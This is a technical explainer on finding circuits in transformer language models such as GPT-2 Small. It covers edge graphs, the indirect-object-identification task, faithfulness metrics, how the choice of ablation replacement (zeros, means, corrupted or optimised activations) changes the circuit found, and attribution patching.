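# Finding circuits in neural networks by thresholding attribution scores and ablating the rest

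## What a circuit is and how one is cut out of a model

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. A researcher picks one behaviour of a trained model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looks for a small set of the model's components that produces it. The circuit is that set of components and the connections between them. To test it, the researcher ablates all the other components, which means replacing their signals during a run to remove their contribution, and checks whether the behaviour remains. Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it is on GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019.

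### A transformer as a graph

A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP, a small feed-forward network. Attention heads mostly move information from one token's position to another, while MLPs transform the information at a position and often supply stored facts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

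No component overwrites what earlier components computed. Each one adds its output vector to a running total, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact: at any depth, the stream is the embedding plus all the outputs so far. The heads within one layer are separate terms of the sum too. Standard code stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding up the products yields the same vector. So the input of any component $v$ is

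$$\text{input}(v) = x_0 + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $z_u$ is the output of component $u$.

The components are the nodes of a graph, and every term of that sum is an edge. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states the rule briefly: a function $f(a+b)$ has one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. Edges can therefore skip layers. A head in the first layer has a direct edge to a head in the twelfth because the first head's output is still a term of the sum there.

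GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The total can be reproduced by counting the edges into each type of component. Each attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together set the positions the head attends to, and the value sets what it copies from them. Each of these inputs has its own edges from the embedding and from every component in earlier layers, which gives 31,320 edges into the 144 heads. Each MLP has one input, with edges from the same sources and from the heads in its own layer, which gives 1,014 edges into the twelve MLPs. The output node has an edge from the embedding and from every head and MLP, which adds the remaining 157.

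Each component adds up its inputs, rescales the sum, and applies a nonlinear function to it, so the effect of cutting two edges together can differ from the sum of the effects of cutting each alone. This causes many of the difficulties in circuit discovery.

Nodes are usually heads and MLPs, but they can also be finer units, such as single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts), as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Some studies also treat the same head at different token positions as different nodes.

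### The task, the prompts and the measurements

The most studied task in the field is indirect object identification, or IOI. One clean prompt (an input that elicits the behaviour) is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right continuation is "Mary". One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and ran GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

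A corrupted prompt is a near-copy of the clean one, changed so that the behaviour or the right answer differs. For the sentence above, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has three unrelated names and no right answer. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Both corruptions keep the grammar the same, so a component that only signals that a name comes next should have much the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts, and swapping one output for the other barely matters. The comparison therefore isolates the choice between the names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, hold that the corrupted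 input largely defines the task.

Most IOI studies measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 17.4 and "John" 14.0, the difference is 3.4. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so "Mary" is $e^{3.4} \approx 30$ times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small.

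The other common measure, KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions over next tokens. For a full model with distribution $P$ and an ablated model with distribution $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token and grows as they part. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.60, "John" 0.02 and everything else together 0.38, and that after ablation the figures are 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69. The ratio of "Mary" to "John" is 30 in both cases, so the logit difference has not moved at all. The KL divergence, treating "everything else" as one outcome, is $0.60\ln 2 + 0.02\ln 2 + 0.38\ln(0.38/0.69) \approx 0.20$. The ablation has halved the model's confidence in the right name, and only the KL divergence registers it. On the other hand the KL divergence also counts changes that have nothing to do with the names,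 and a researcher who cares only about the choice between "Mary" and "John" may not want those.

### The mask and the ablated run

Once the graph is fixed, a circuit is a subset of its edges. We can write it as a mask with one entry $i_e$ for each edge $e$, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if it does not. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses the same definition for vision transformers, so it is not specific to language models. GPT-2 Small has $2^{32{,}491}$ possible masks, which is too many to try them all.

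Testing one mask takes a single modified run on the clean prompt. Kept edges carry the value that the model computes during that run, and all other edges carry a replacement value. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input of each node $v$ becomes

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where $z'_u$ is the replacement. They take it from a run on the corrupted prompt; other researchers use zeros or averages. If every $i_e$ is 1, this is the ordinary run on the clean prompt. If every $i_e$ is 0 and the replacements are corrupted activations, it is the run on the corrupted prompt.

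Suppose a late head has three incoming edges, from the embedding, an earlier head $h$ and an MLP $m$. If the mask keeps only the edge from $h$, the late head receives $x'_0 + z_h + z'_m$, so anything it gets from the clean prompt has to come through $h$. Here $z_h$ is the output of $h$ in the same modified run, where most of the inputs to $h$ may have been replaced, so it generally differs from the output of $h$ in a clean run. A circuit preserves a set of paths from the input to the output, so keeping the edge from $h$ has no effect unless a chain of kept edges leads from the clean prompt to $h$. Without such a chain, $h$ just reproduces its corrupted activation.

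Masking edges is also more selective than masking nodes. Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component, whereas an edge mask can let the output of $h$ reach one later head intact and send a replacement to another. Miller and colleagues point out that ablating whole nodes disturbs many more causal pathways and may have unintended side effects.

### Faithfulness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's output. The simplest measure is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. In the IOI task, this is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%. A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out heads that lower the right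 name's logit relative to the wrong name's, and GPT-2 Small contains such heads. The score is negative if the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

This version treats a logit difference of zero as the floor. That is reasonable if the corrupted prompt leaves the two names level, and misleading if it reverses them. A normalised form fixes the scale at both ends:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

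Here $m$ is the average logit difference (or another task measure), $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The normalised score is 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model. Mueller and colleagues use this form in their benchmark, and Hanna and colleagues use one that is equivalent when the replacements are corrupted activations. Normalising can change the result considerably. Suppose $m$ is 3.4 for the full model, 2.7 for the circuit, and −3.4 for the fully ablated model because "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt. The plain share is then 2.7/3.4, or 79%, while the normalised score is 6.1/6.8, or 0.90.

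In some papers, a lower faithfulness score means a more faithful circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, defines faithfulness as an average distance between model and circuit, using a measure such as KL divergence. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check whether higher or lower is better. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good circuit, since *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) documents many pairs of circuits in which faithfulness ranks the worse one higher.

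A faithful circuit is interesting only if it is also small. A mask with a 1 for every edge leaves the run unchanged, so the whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit for every task, but it explains nothing. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 Small's edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

The stricter requirement is minimality, which means that removing any component makes the circuit less faithful. A minimal circuit is not necessarily the smallest one possible, because a quite different and smaller set of edges might be equally faithful.

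Redundancy complicates the definition. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which suffices. A circuit containing both fails the plain test, because removing a node from one mechanism leaves the other to do the work, yet the model does use both. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for something more lenient. For each node $v$ in the circuit $C$ there must be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

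$$\big|\,F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\,\big| \text{ is large,}$$

with $F$ the average logit difference. In the example, $K$ would be the whole of the other mechanism.

### From pruning to automated discovery

Masks and importance scores were used to prune neural networks before they were used to find circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) traces the lineage to pruning, which LeCun, Denker and Solla were already doing in 1989. Pruning masks weights to make a network sparser, usually to save memory or time. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) applied the idea to attention heads. It attached a mask variable to each head, scored the head by how sensitive the model's loss was to that variable, sorted the heads by score and removed them one after another. This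 is most of the procedure now used to find circuits, but the purpose was different. Pruning is meant to produce a smaller or faster model that still works, whereas a circuit search is meant to identify which parts of the original model produce its behavior, even if its runs are slower than ordinary ones.

The idea of a circuit came from work on image models, where Olah and colleagues described circuits in 2020 with features as nodes. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind a natural behaviour of a language model, choosing which name to output. They started at the logits, found the attention heads that directly affected the choice of name, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input, studying at each step what the heads attended to. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, including heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer attention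 away from it and heads that copy the remaining name to the output. They did not intervene on the MLPs, so the MLPs' role remained largely unknown.

Work of this kind takes a lot of labour for each behaviour. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues set out the common workflow and automated its slowest part, the search for important edges, with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time. Their edge-by-edge graph is now the standard representation, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Later methods use gradients to estimate the importance of all the edges at once, which makes larger models practical to study. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one of these methods to open models with three to four billion parameters. The notion of a circuit has also become more modest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally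 as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, and accept that the circuit found depends on the method.

The procedure now runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose the task and the graph: write clean and corrupted prompts, pick a measure such as the logit difference, and decide what counts as a node.
2. Choose the replacement, the value that stands in for a removed signal.
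3. Give every component an attribution score, a number that measures or estimates how much the output changes when that component alone is ablated.
4. Set a threshold, either a minimum score or a number of edges, and keep what passes. For the animacy circuits the researchers tried budgets from 30 edges upwards and kept the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness.
5. Test the circuit: ablate everything outside it, measure faithfulness, and check whether anything inside it could go as well.
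6. Use it, by working out what each component contributes or by intervening on the components to change the behaviour.

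## Choosing what replaces a removed signal: zeros, averages or corrupted activations

No way of removing a component's signal is neutral. Dropping a term from the sum that a later component takes as input sets that term to zero, and zero is still a value that affects the later component's output.

Three replacements are common. Early circuit work on image models and on in-context learning used zeros, Wang and colleagues used averages in 2022, and Geiger and colleagues prescribed the component's own value on a different input in 2021. Conmy and colleagues, who give this history, chose the third for ACDC because more projects had used it, but repeated their experiments with zeros. Some work on where models store facts instead adds random noise to the embeddings.

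### What each replacement deletes

Take a set of prompts and split a component's output into its average over the set, $\mu_u$, and a deviation that depends on the prompt:

$$z_u(x) = \mu_u + \delta_u(x)$$

With $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, ablation changes the component's signal by

$$\text{zeros: } -\mu_u - \delta_u(x) \qquad \text{mean: } -\delta_u(x) \qquad \text{corrupted: } \delta_u(x') - \delta_u(x)$$

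Zero ablation removes a component's entire output. Mean ablation keeps the average output and removes only the clean prompt's deviation from it. Corrupted-activation ablation also keeps the average, but replaces the clean prompt's deviation with the corrupted prompt's.

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two components, A and B. A contributes 7 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, which is a constant 5 plus or minus 2 depending on the prompt. B contributes 5 on both. The output is 12 on the clean prompt and 8 on the corrupted one. We measure the effect of removing a component by how far the output falls from 12.

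| | Zeros | Mean | Corrupted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes, instead of 7 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Cost of removing A | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost of removing B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept at a threshold of 3 | A and B | neither | A only |

All of these measurements are correct. The output depends on B, which supplies 5 of the 12 units, but B carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on which of those two facts the researcher cares about. In the mean column, A misses the threshold even though it is the only component that distinguishes the prompts. The mean lies halfway between 7 and 3, so substituting it changes the output half as much as substituting the corrupted value. A threshold chosen for one replacement therefore can't be reused for another.

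Zeros and corrupted activations also give different results when the researcher tests the circuit. Suppose the circuit is A alone. If the test replaces B with its corrupted value, B still writes 5, the output is 12 and the circuit looks perfect. If the test replaces B with zero, the output falls to 7.

The choice of replacement also changes how components rank in a real model. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) removed each of GPT-2 Small's 156 attention heads and MLPs in turn on the IOI task and measured the damage with KL divergence. The ranking from matched corrupted prompts had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from mean ablation and 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation. Thresholding keeps the top-ranked components, so at a correlation of 0.59, zero ablation and corrupted prompts could produce quite different circuits.

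### Zeros

Zero ablation needs no second prompt and no set of prompts to average over, so a researcher can apply it to any text. It is also the only one of the three methods that can reveal components that do the same thing on every prompt. In the IOI task, swapping in corrupted activations barely disturbs a component that only signals that a name comes next, whereas zeroing it may stop the model from producing a name at all. Zeros are also the obvious choice for pruning, which removes the component, because zeroing a component's output is generally equivalent to zeroing its weights.

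The main objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary reference point. Later components read only the sum of A and B, so we can move the constant 5 from A to B without changing the model's output on any prompt. A now writes 2 or −2, and B always writes 10. Zeroing A then changes the sum by 2 and zeroing B changes it by 10, so the threshold of 3 drops A, the only component that distinguishes the prompts. Replacing either component's output with its mean or its corrupted activation has the same effect as before the move, because the constant cancels out. The same is true of two heads in the same transformer layer, because later components read their outputs as a sum and training doesn't determine how a constant is split between them.

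Zero ablation can also miss a component that conveys information by being inactive. If a component outputs 0 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, zeroing it on the clean prompt changes nothing, even though its output of 0 helps distinguish the two prompts.

The other objection is that the downstream layers were trained with B's constant 5 always present, so removing it gives them inputs unlike any they received in training. Miller and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can both take a model well outside its usual range of activations and make its outputs noisy. A large effect under zero ablation may then reflect a general breakdown rather than the component's part in the task. Even when Li and Janson zero a component, they leave its output at the first position unchanged and treat it as part of the architecture. That position holds a padding token which is the same in every prompt,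 and attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal.

### Averages

Mean ablation avoids the arbitrary zero point by replacing each removed component's output with its average, but that average depends on which prompts are included. In the example, the mean of 5 comes from averaging over both clean and corrupted prompts. If A's output is 7 on every clean prompt, the average over clean prompts alone is also 7, and removing A appears to have no effect.

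The IOI task has a version of this problem. Every clean prompt repeats a name, so if a component signals only that a name is repeated, replacing its output with its average over clean prompts would preserve that signal. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated. The choice of prompts seems to have had little effect on how single components rank on this task. Li and Janson tried averaging over each set, and the two resulting rankings agreed about equally well with the ranking from matched corrupted prompts (0.825 and 0.833).

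The size of the set matters too, because researchers usually compute a separate average for each position. If only one prompt in the set is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's activation, and the ablation removes nothing. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples and still had to pool the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt to avoid this. Wang and colleagues used about seven examples per sentence template.

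An average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, A writes 7 or 3, but never their average, 5. Conmy and colleagues cite an argument by Chan and colleagues (2022) that averages, like zeros, are too far from any activation the model could have. This does no harm if the rest of the model is linear in the component's output, because its response to the average is then the average of its responses. But attention and MLPs are not linear, so the response to the average of two values may resemble neither of the responses to the values themselves.

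### Corrupted activations

A corrupted activation is a vector that the model has produced on a real prompt. More importantly, whatever the original and corrupted prompts share, such as their grammar, drops out of the comparison. Researchers who want to know how GPT-2 Small chooses between "Mary" and "John" usually don't want the circuit to include components that only help the model produce English.

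The way the researcher builds the pair of prompts determines what differs between the two runs. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so activations at every position before the first changed word are identical in both runs. When only the second "John" changes, as in the corruption that Hanna and colleagues use, swapping activations anywhere in "When John and Mary went to the store" has no effect. The corruption with three unrelated names also changes the first two names, so it can reveal the components that store "Mary" at that name's position. Both corruptions are reasonable, but they can give different circuits.

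The two prompts also have to line up word for word, and for some behaviours no such pair exists. Li and Janson give the example of studying the word "not" by comparing "Paris is a city in the country of" with the same sentence negated. The extra word shifts everything after it by one place, so the activation at "city" is replaced with the one from "a". Swapping two sentences in a set of directions causes the same problem, as does misspelling a word so that it splits into different tokens. Misalignment also affects standard tasks. When Li and Janson took replacements from randomly chosen prompts of the same task, the loss was relatively low for Greater-Than (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), whose prompts all follow one template, and relatively high for IOI, whose templates differ in sentence structure.

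Replacements also differ in the information they insert. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model needed, while what they call spoofing inserts information that is wrong for the prompt. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. A model that responds sensibly to losing this information should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original output, which gave the correct label a probability of 1, is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. In the two-component example, using the mean changes the output by 2 because it deletes A's deviation of +2. Using the corrupted value changes the output by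 4 because it deletes the +2 and then inserts −2, which moves the output towards the other prompt's answer.

Spoofing can also give the model contradictory information. The replaced components carry names from the corrupted prompt, while the retained ones carry names from the clean prompt. Each activation is realistic by itself, but the combination may never have occurred in training.

### Models with a known program

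Judging which replacement finds the right circuit is hard when the right circuit is unknown. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short, known program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models. One, X-Proportion, computes at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x yields 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The other, Reverse, reverses a list.

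The search's score is the area under a curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and ordering the edges at random gives about 0.5. With corrupted activations, ACDC scored 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200 on Reverse. With zeros, it scored 1.000 on both, and any threshold above zero recovered the circuit exactly.

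Miller and colleagues examined the X-Proportion case in 2024 and concluded that the apparent advantage of zeros came from how the reference circuit was chosen. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and the reference circuit includes an edge from the input to the second head. According to the program, the head uses that edge only to get the position of each token. The third position has the same encoding in every prompt, so swapping in a corrupted activation preserves the positional information and does not harm performance, while zeros destroy that information. This edge is component B from the example. Conmy and colleagues had defined the reference circuit as the edges that matter under zero ablation, so when their search used corrupted activations, it was marked wrong for missing edges that don't matter under that ablation.

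Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit as the edges that matter when corrupted activations replace the removed signal. They also adapted two rival search methods to work on edges. ACDC and both rivals then recovered the circuits of both models perfectly. The program doesn't determine which reference is right, because one can count reading the position as part of computing a proportion or take it as given. Changing the reference after a poor result is therefore less suspect here than it would normally be. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define an optimal circuit, and that "the ablation partly determines the task."

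This account fits poorly with an appendix in which Conmy and colleagues say they randomised the positional encodings in the corrupted Tracr inputs, because ACDC would otherwise miss the components that depend only on position. If they did so in the runs behind the 0.679, the edge's activation did differ between the prompts, and the low score must have another explanation. This does not affect the perfect recovery that Miller and colleagues obtained, since it comes from their own runs.

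Tracr models are also unusually well suited to zero ablation. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of their weights and activations are already zero. Zero is therefore well within the range that later layers handle, which is much less certain in a trained model. The paper's benchmark, InterpBench, is more realistic. It contains 86 transformers trained to follow known circuits, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. During training, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues swapped the activations of components outside the circuit between inputs and penalised any change in the output, so that those components would not contribute to it.

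This procedure defines the benchmark's correct circuit using one type of replacement. A component outside that circuit may not vary in any way that matters, but Gupta and colleagues note that it can still contribute a constant. Zeroing the component could therefore change the output even though the benchmark counts it as irrelevant. A fair test of a zero-ablation method on InterpBench would first have to measure how much these constants contribute. Otherwise, the benchmark might penalize the method for including components that do affect the output when zeroed.

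### Trained language models under both replacements

The result of the Tracr experiments reverses on language models. The table gives ACDC's AUC on the three language tasks for which Conmy and colleagues had a published circuit as reference, with the Tracr scores for comparison. In the Docstring task, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name.

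| Task | How the reference circuit arose | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Known program, edges needed under zeros | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reverse | Known program, edges needed under zeros | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Docstring | Activations swapped between prompts | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | Activations swapped between prompts | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | Averages over corrupted prompts | 0.869 | 0.539 |

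In every row, the replacement closer to the one used to find the reference circuit scores better. Much of the apparent difference between zeros and corrupted activations may therefore reflect how well each matches the choices of the people who made the reference circuit. Miller and colleagues give the same warning about all comparisons of search methods against a "ground truth" that somebody found with a different ablation.

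Zeros do seem to be inherently worse on Docstring, because they also do worse in a comparison that doesn't use a reference circuit. At the same threshold, ACDC with corrupted activations returned 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67 from the full model. With zeros, it returned 177 edges with a divergence of 3.35, so the circuit was larger and less faithful. The average logit difference of the circuit found with zeros was −2.9, compared with 0.48 for the full model, which means that on average the circuit gave the wrong variable name a higher logit than the right one.

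The induction task gave the opposite result. Induction is the continuation of a repeated pattern: after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley". Conmy and colleagues used a two-layer, attention-only model with 305 edges, and measured the KL divergence at the points in 40 passages of web text where a pair of tokens recurs. All three search methods found circuits with generally lower divergence when they used zeros. Conmy and colleagues also show two example circuits that ACDC found at the same threshold, one with each replacement. Both contain the three heads that earlier work had identified, two that continue the pattern and one that attends to the previous token.

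They say it is unclear why the more destructive replacement should give better results, but tentatively suggest that the model contains components that work against the right answer, and that zeros disrupt these more. In a control experiment, they shuffled the model's weights so that it could no longer do induction, then used each method to search for a subgraph that would match the original model's output. No such circuit should exist, yet zeros gave lower divergences here too, and two of the three methods made some progress on the shuffled model when they used zeros. Part of the advantage of zeros on induction may therefore come from having more freedom to change the output by removing components, rather than from finding the mechanism.

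### The best constant

Li and Janson's proposal, optimal ablation, also replaces a component with a constant, but finds the constant by optimisation. For a component A, the replacement is the value that does the least damage on average over the prompts of the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big) \,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when A is fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between the two. The circuit experiments use KL divergence for $L$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

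The reasoning behind this definition is that a constant carries no information about the prompt, so every constant deletes the same information. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The least damaging constant therefore gives the best available estimate of the damage from deletion alone. Its damage is also no greater than the expected damage of any random replacement drawn independently of the prompt, because that expected damage is an average over the constants the replacement could turn out to be. This comparison covers zeros, means and activations from randomly chosen prompts, but not matched corrupted prompts, which share most of their words with the clean prompt and can therefore carry information about it.

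If the rest of the model is linear and the distance is squared error, the best constant is the mean, which is 5 for both A and B in the two-component example. If the model is nonlinear, the best constant can differ from the mean. Suppose A writes 7 and 3 equally often, and a later component passes on only the amount by which A exceeds 6, which is 1 when A writes 7 and 0 when A writes 3. Fixing A at its mean of 5 always gives 0, with an average squared error of 0.5. Fixing A at 6.5 always gives 0.5, midway between the two original outputs, which halves the error to 0.25.

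For the median head or MLP on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zeros, 33% of the loss under the mean and 89% of the loss under matched corrupted activations. The best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best ones under matched corrupted activations, 62% lower than under the mean and 88% lower than under activations from random prompts. The 32% gap is the most informative, because matched corrupted activations delete no more information than a constant does, and may delete less, yet they raised the loss more. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss to spoofing.

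Li and Janson also compared the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand with the best circuits found by an automated search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the manual one on IOI, and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other replacements, circuits smaller than the manual one had 84–85% lower loss on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson take this as support for their method because they assume that the manual circuits, which rest on careful study of the model, probably contain the components that matter. A reader who doubts that assumption could take the same figures as evidence that optimal ablation makes the manual circuits look better than they are.

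Some of the lower loss comes from tuning the constants. Li and Janson's random IOI circuits of 400–500 edges had an average loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, 36% lower than the 4.26 under matched corrupted activations. So a low loss under optimal ablation is evidence for a circuit only if random circuits of similar size do much worse. Li and Janson's optimised circuits easily meet this condition, with a loss of 0.18, and further training of the constants tended not to improve the random circuits much. This is reasonable evidence that the constants don't produce the behaviour by themselves.

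The method has several costs:

- The best constants depend on which other components are missing, so in principle every candidate circuit needs its own. This rules out ACDC and other methods that consider edges one at a time. The search has to learn the mask and the constants together.
- Scoring one finished circuit took 10,000 batches of training. With zeros, averages or corrupted activations no training is needed.
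- The tuned constants may bring out a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.
- Some spoofing can remain. If a component always carries a strong, exact signal, there may be no value that later layers treat as "don't know".

Optimal ablation also misses anything that stays constant over its prompts, as mean ablation does. If A's output were 7 on every prompt of the task, the best constant would be 7, and the method would leave A out of the circuit.

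### Matching the replacement to the question

The choice of replacement depends on what the explanation may take for granted. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means if the circuit should explain only which name it outputs, given that it will output one. The same reasoning applies to the other replacements.

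- **To find everything the behaviour needs, including what runs identically on every prompt, use zeros.** Expect a larger circuit, and treat a high score as provisional until there is some check that the model hasn't simply broken down.
- **To find what makes the model answer one prompt differently from another, use corrupted activations.** The corrupted prompt should change only the feature in question and keep the words aligned. Its wording belongs in the statement of the result, since another corruption defines another task.
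- **To find what carries information about the prompt when no matched prompt exists, use the mean**, taken over a large set in which the feature of interest varies. Optimal ablation does the same job with less spoofing, for those who can afford the training.

The same replacement should be used to compute the scores, test the circuit and evaluate any reference circuit. Otherwise a mismatch between replacements can look like a fault in the circuit. Even the published IOI circuit's measured faithfulness changes with the ablation method. If a conclusion depends on whether a component belongs in the circuit, it is worth scoring that component under two kinds of replacement. If replacing it with zeros hurts performance a lot, but replacing it with activations from several different corrupted inputs has no effect, the component is probably supplying a constant, as B does. The researcher can then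 decide explicitly whether the explanation should include it.

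## Scoring the components

The most direct way to score an edge is to ablate it, run the model again and record how much the output changes. With $m$ for the task measure, such as the logit difference, the exact score of edge $e$ is

$$S(e) = m(\text{clean run with } e \text{ replaced}) - m(\text{clean run})$$

Each edge's score is for a masked run in which only that edge has a mask value of 0. A negative score means that the edge supports the right answer, and a positive score means that it works against it. Researchers average the scores over many pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They usually rank edges by absolute value so that the circuit can include both kinds.

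### Exact scores

Each edge needs its own forward pass, so scoring GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges takes that many passes for each pair of prompts, plus one run on each prompt to record the ordinary activations. With 1,000 pairs, the total exceeds 32 million. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this took too much compute for GPT-2 Small and calculated exact scores only for the smaller Docstring model. Finer nodes require even more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron once per token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

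Exact scores take little compute when there are only a few large components. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, gave a recording of rain to a vision transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its value on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Replacing the first MLP's output raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. Unlike the score above, which removes a signal from a run that has the behaviour, this experiment inserts one into a run that lacks it.

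Ablating an edge in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give different scores. Suppose two edges carry signals $a$ and $b$, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is $\min(a+b,\,1)$. If we ablate either edge alone in the clean run, the other keeps the output at 1, so both edges have an exact score of 0. A threshold then drops both, and the output falls to 0. Restoring either edge in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1.

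ACDC partly avoids this problem because it keeps rejected edges ablated while it tests the others. It would remove the first of the two edges, then keep the second because removing that one too would lower performance by 1. But it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests.

### A linear estimate from one backward pass

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the exact scores without the reruns. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge in the graph and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

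Ablating the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. The gradient $\nabla_v m$ gives the rate at which the task measure changes with each entry of that input. A first-order Taylor expansion treats this rate as constant:

$$m(\text{input}(v) + z'_u - z_u) \approx m(\text{input}(v)) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

Subtracting the clean value leaves the EAP score:

$$\hat S(e) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m$$

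One forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients. GPT-2 Small has 157 senders (the embedding, the heads and the MLPs) and 445 inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the output node). Scoring all 32,491 edges therefore requires only 157 differences and 445 gradients, which take three passes to compute instead of more than 32,000.

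If the researcher replaces activations with zeros, $z'_u = 0$ and the score becomes $-z_u^\top \nabla_v m$, or minus the activation times the gradient. A component's constant output then counts towards its score, as it did for B in the two-component example from the previous section. EAP reproduces the exact scores in that example for any replacement, because the model is linear.

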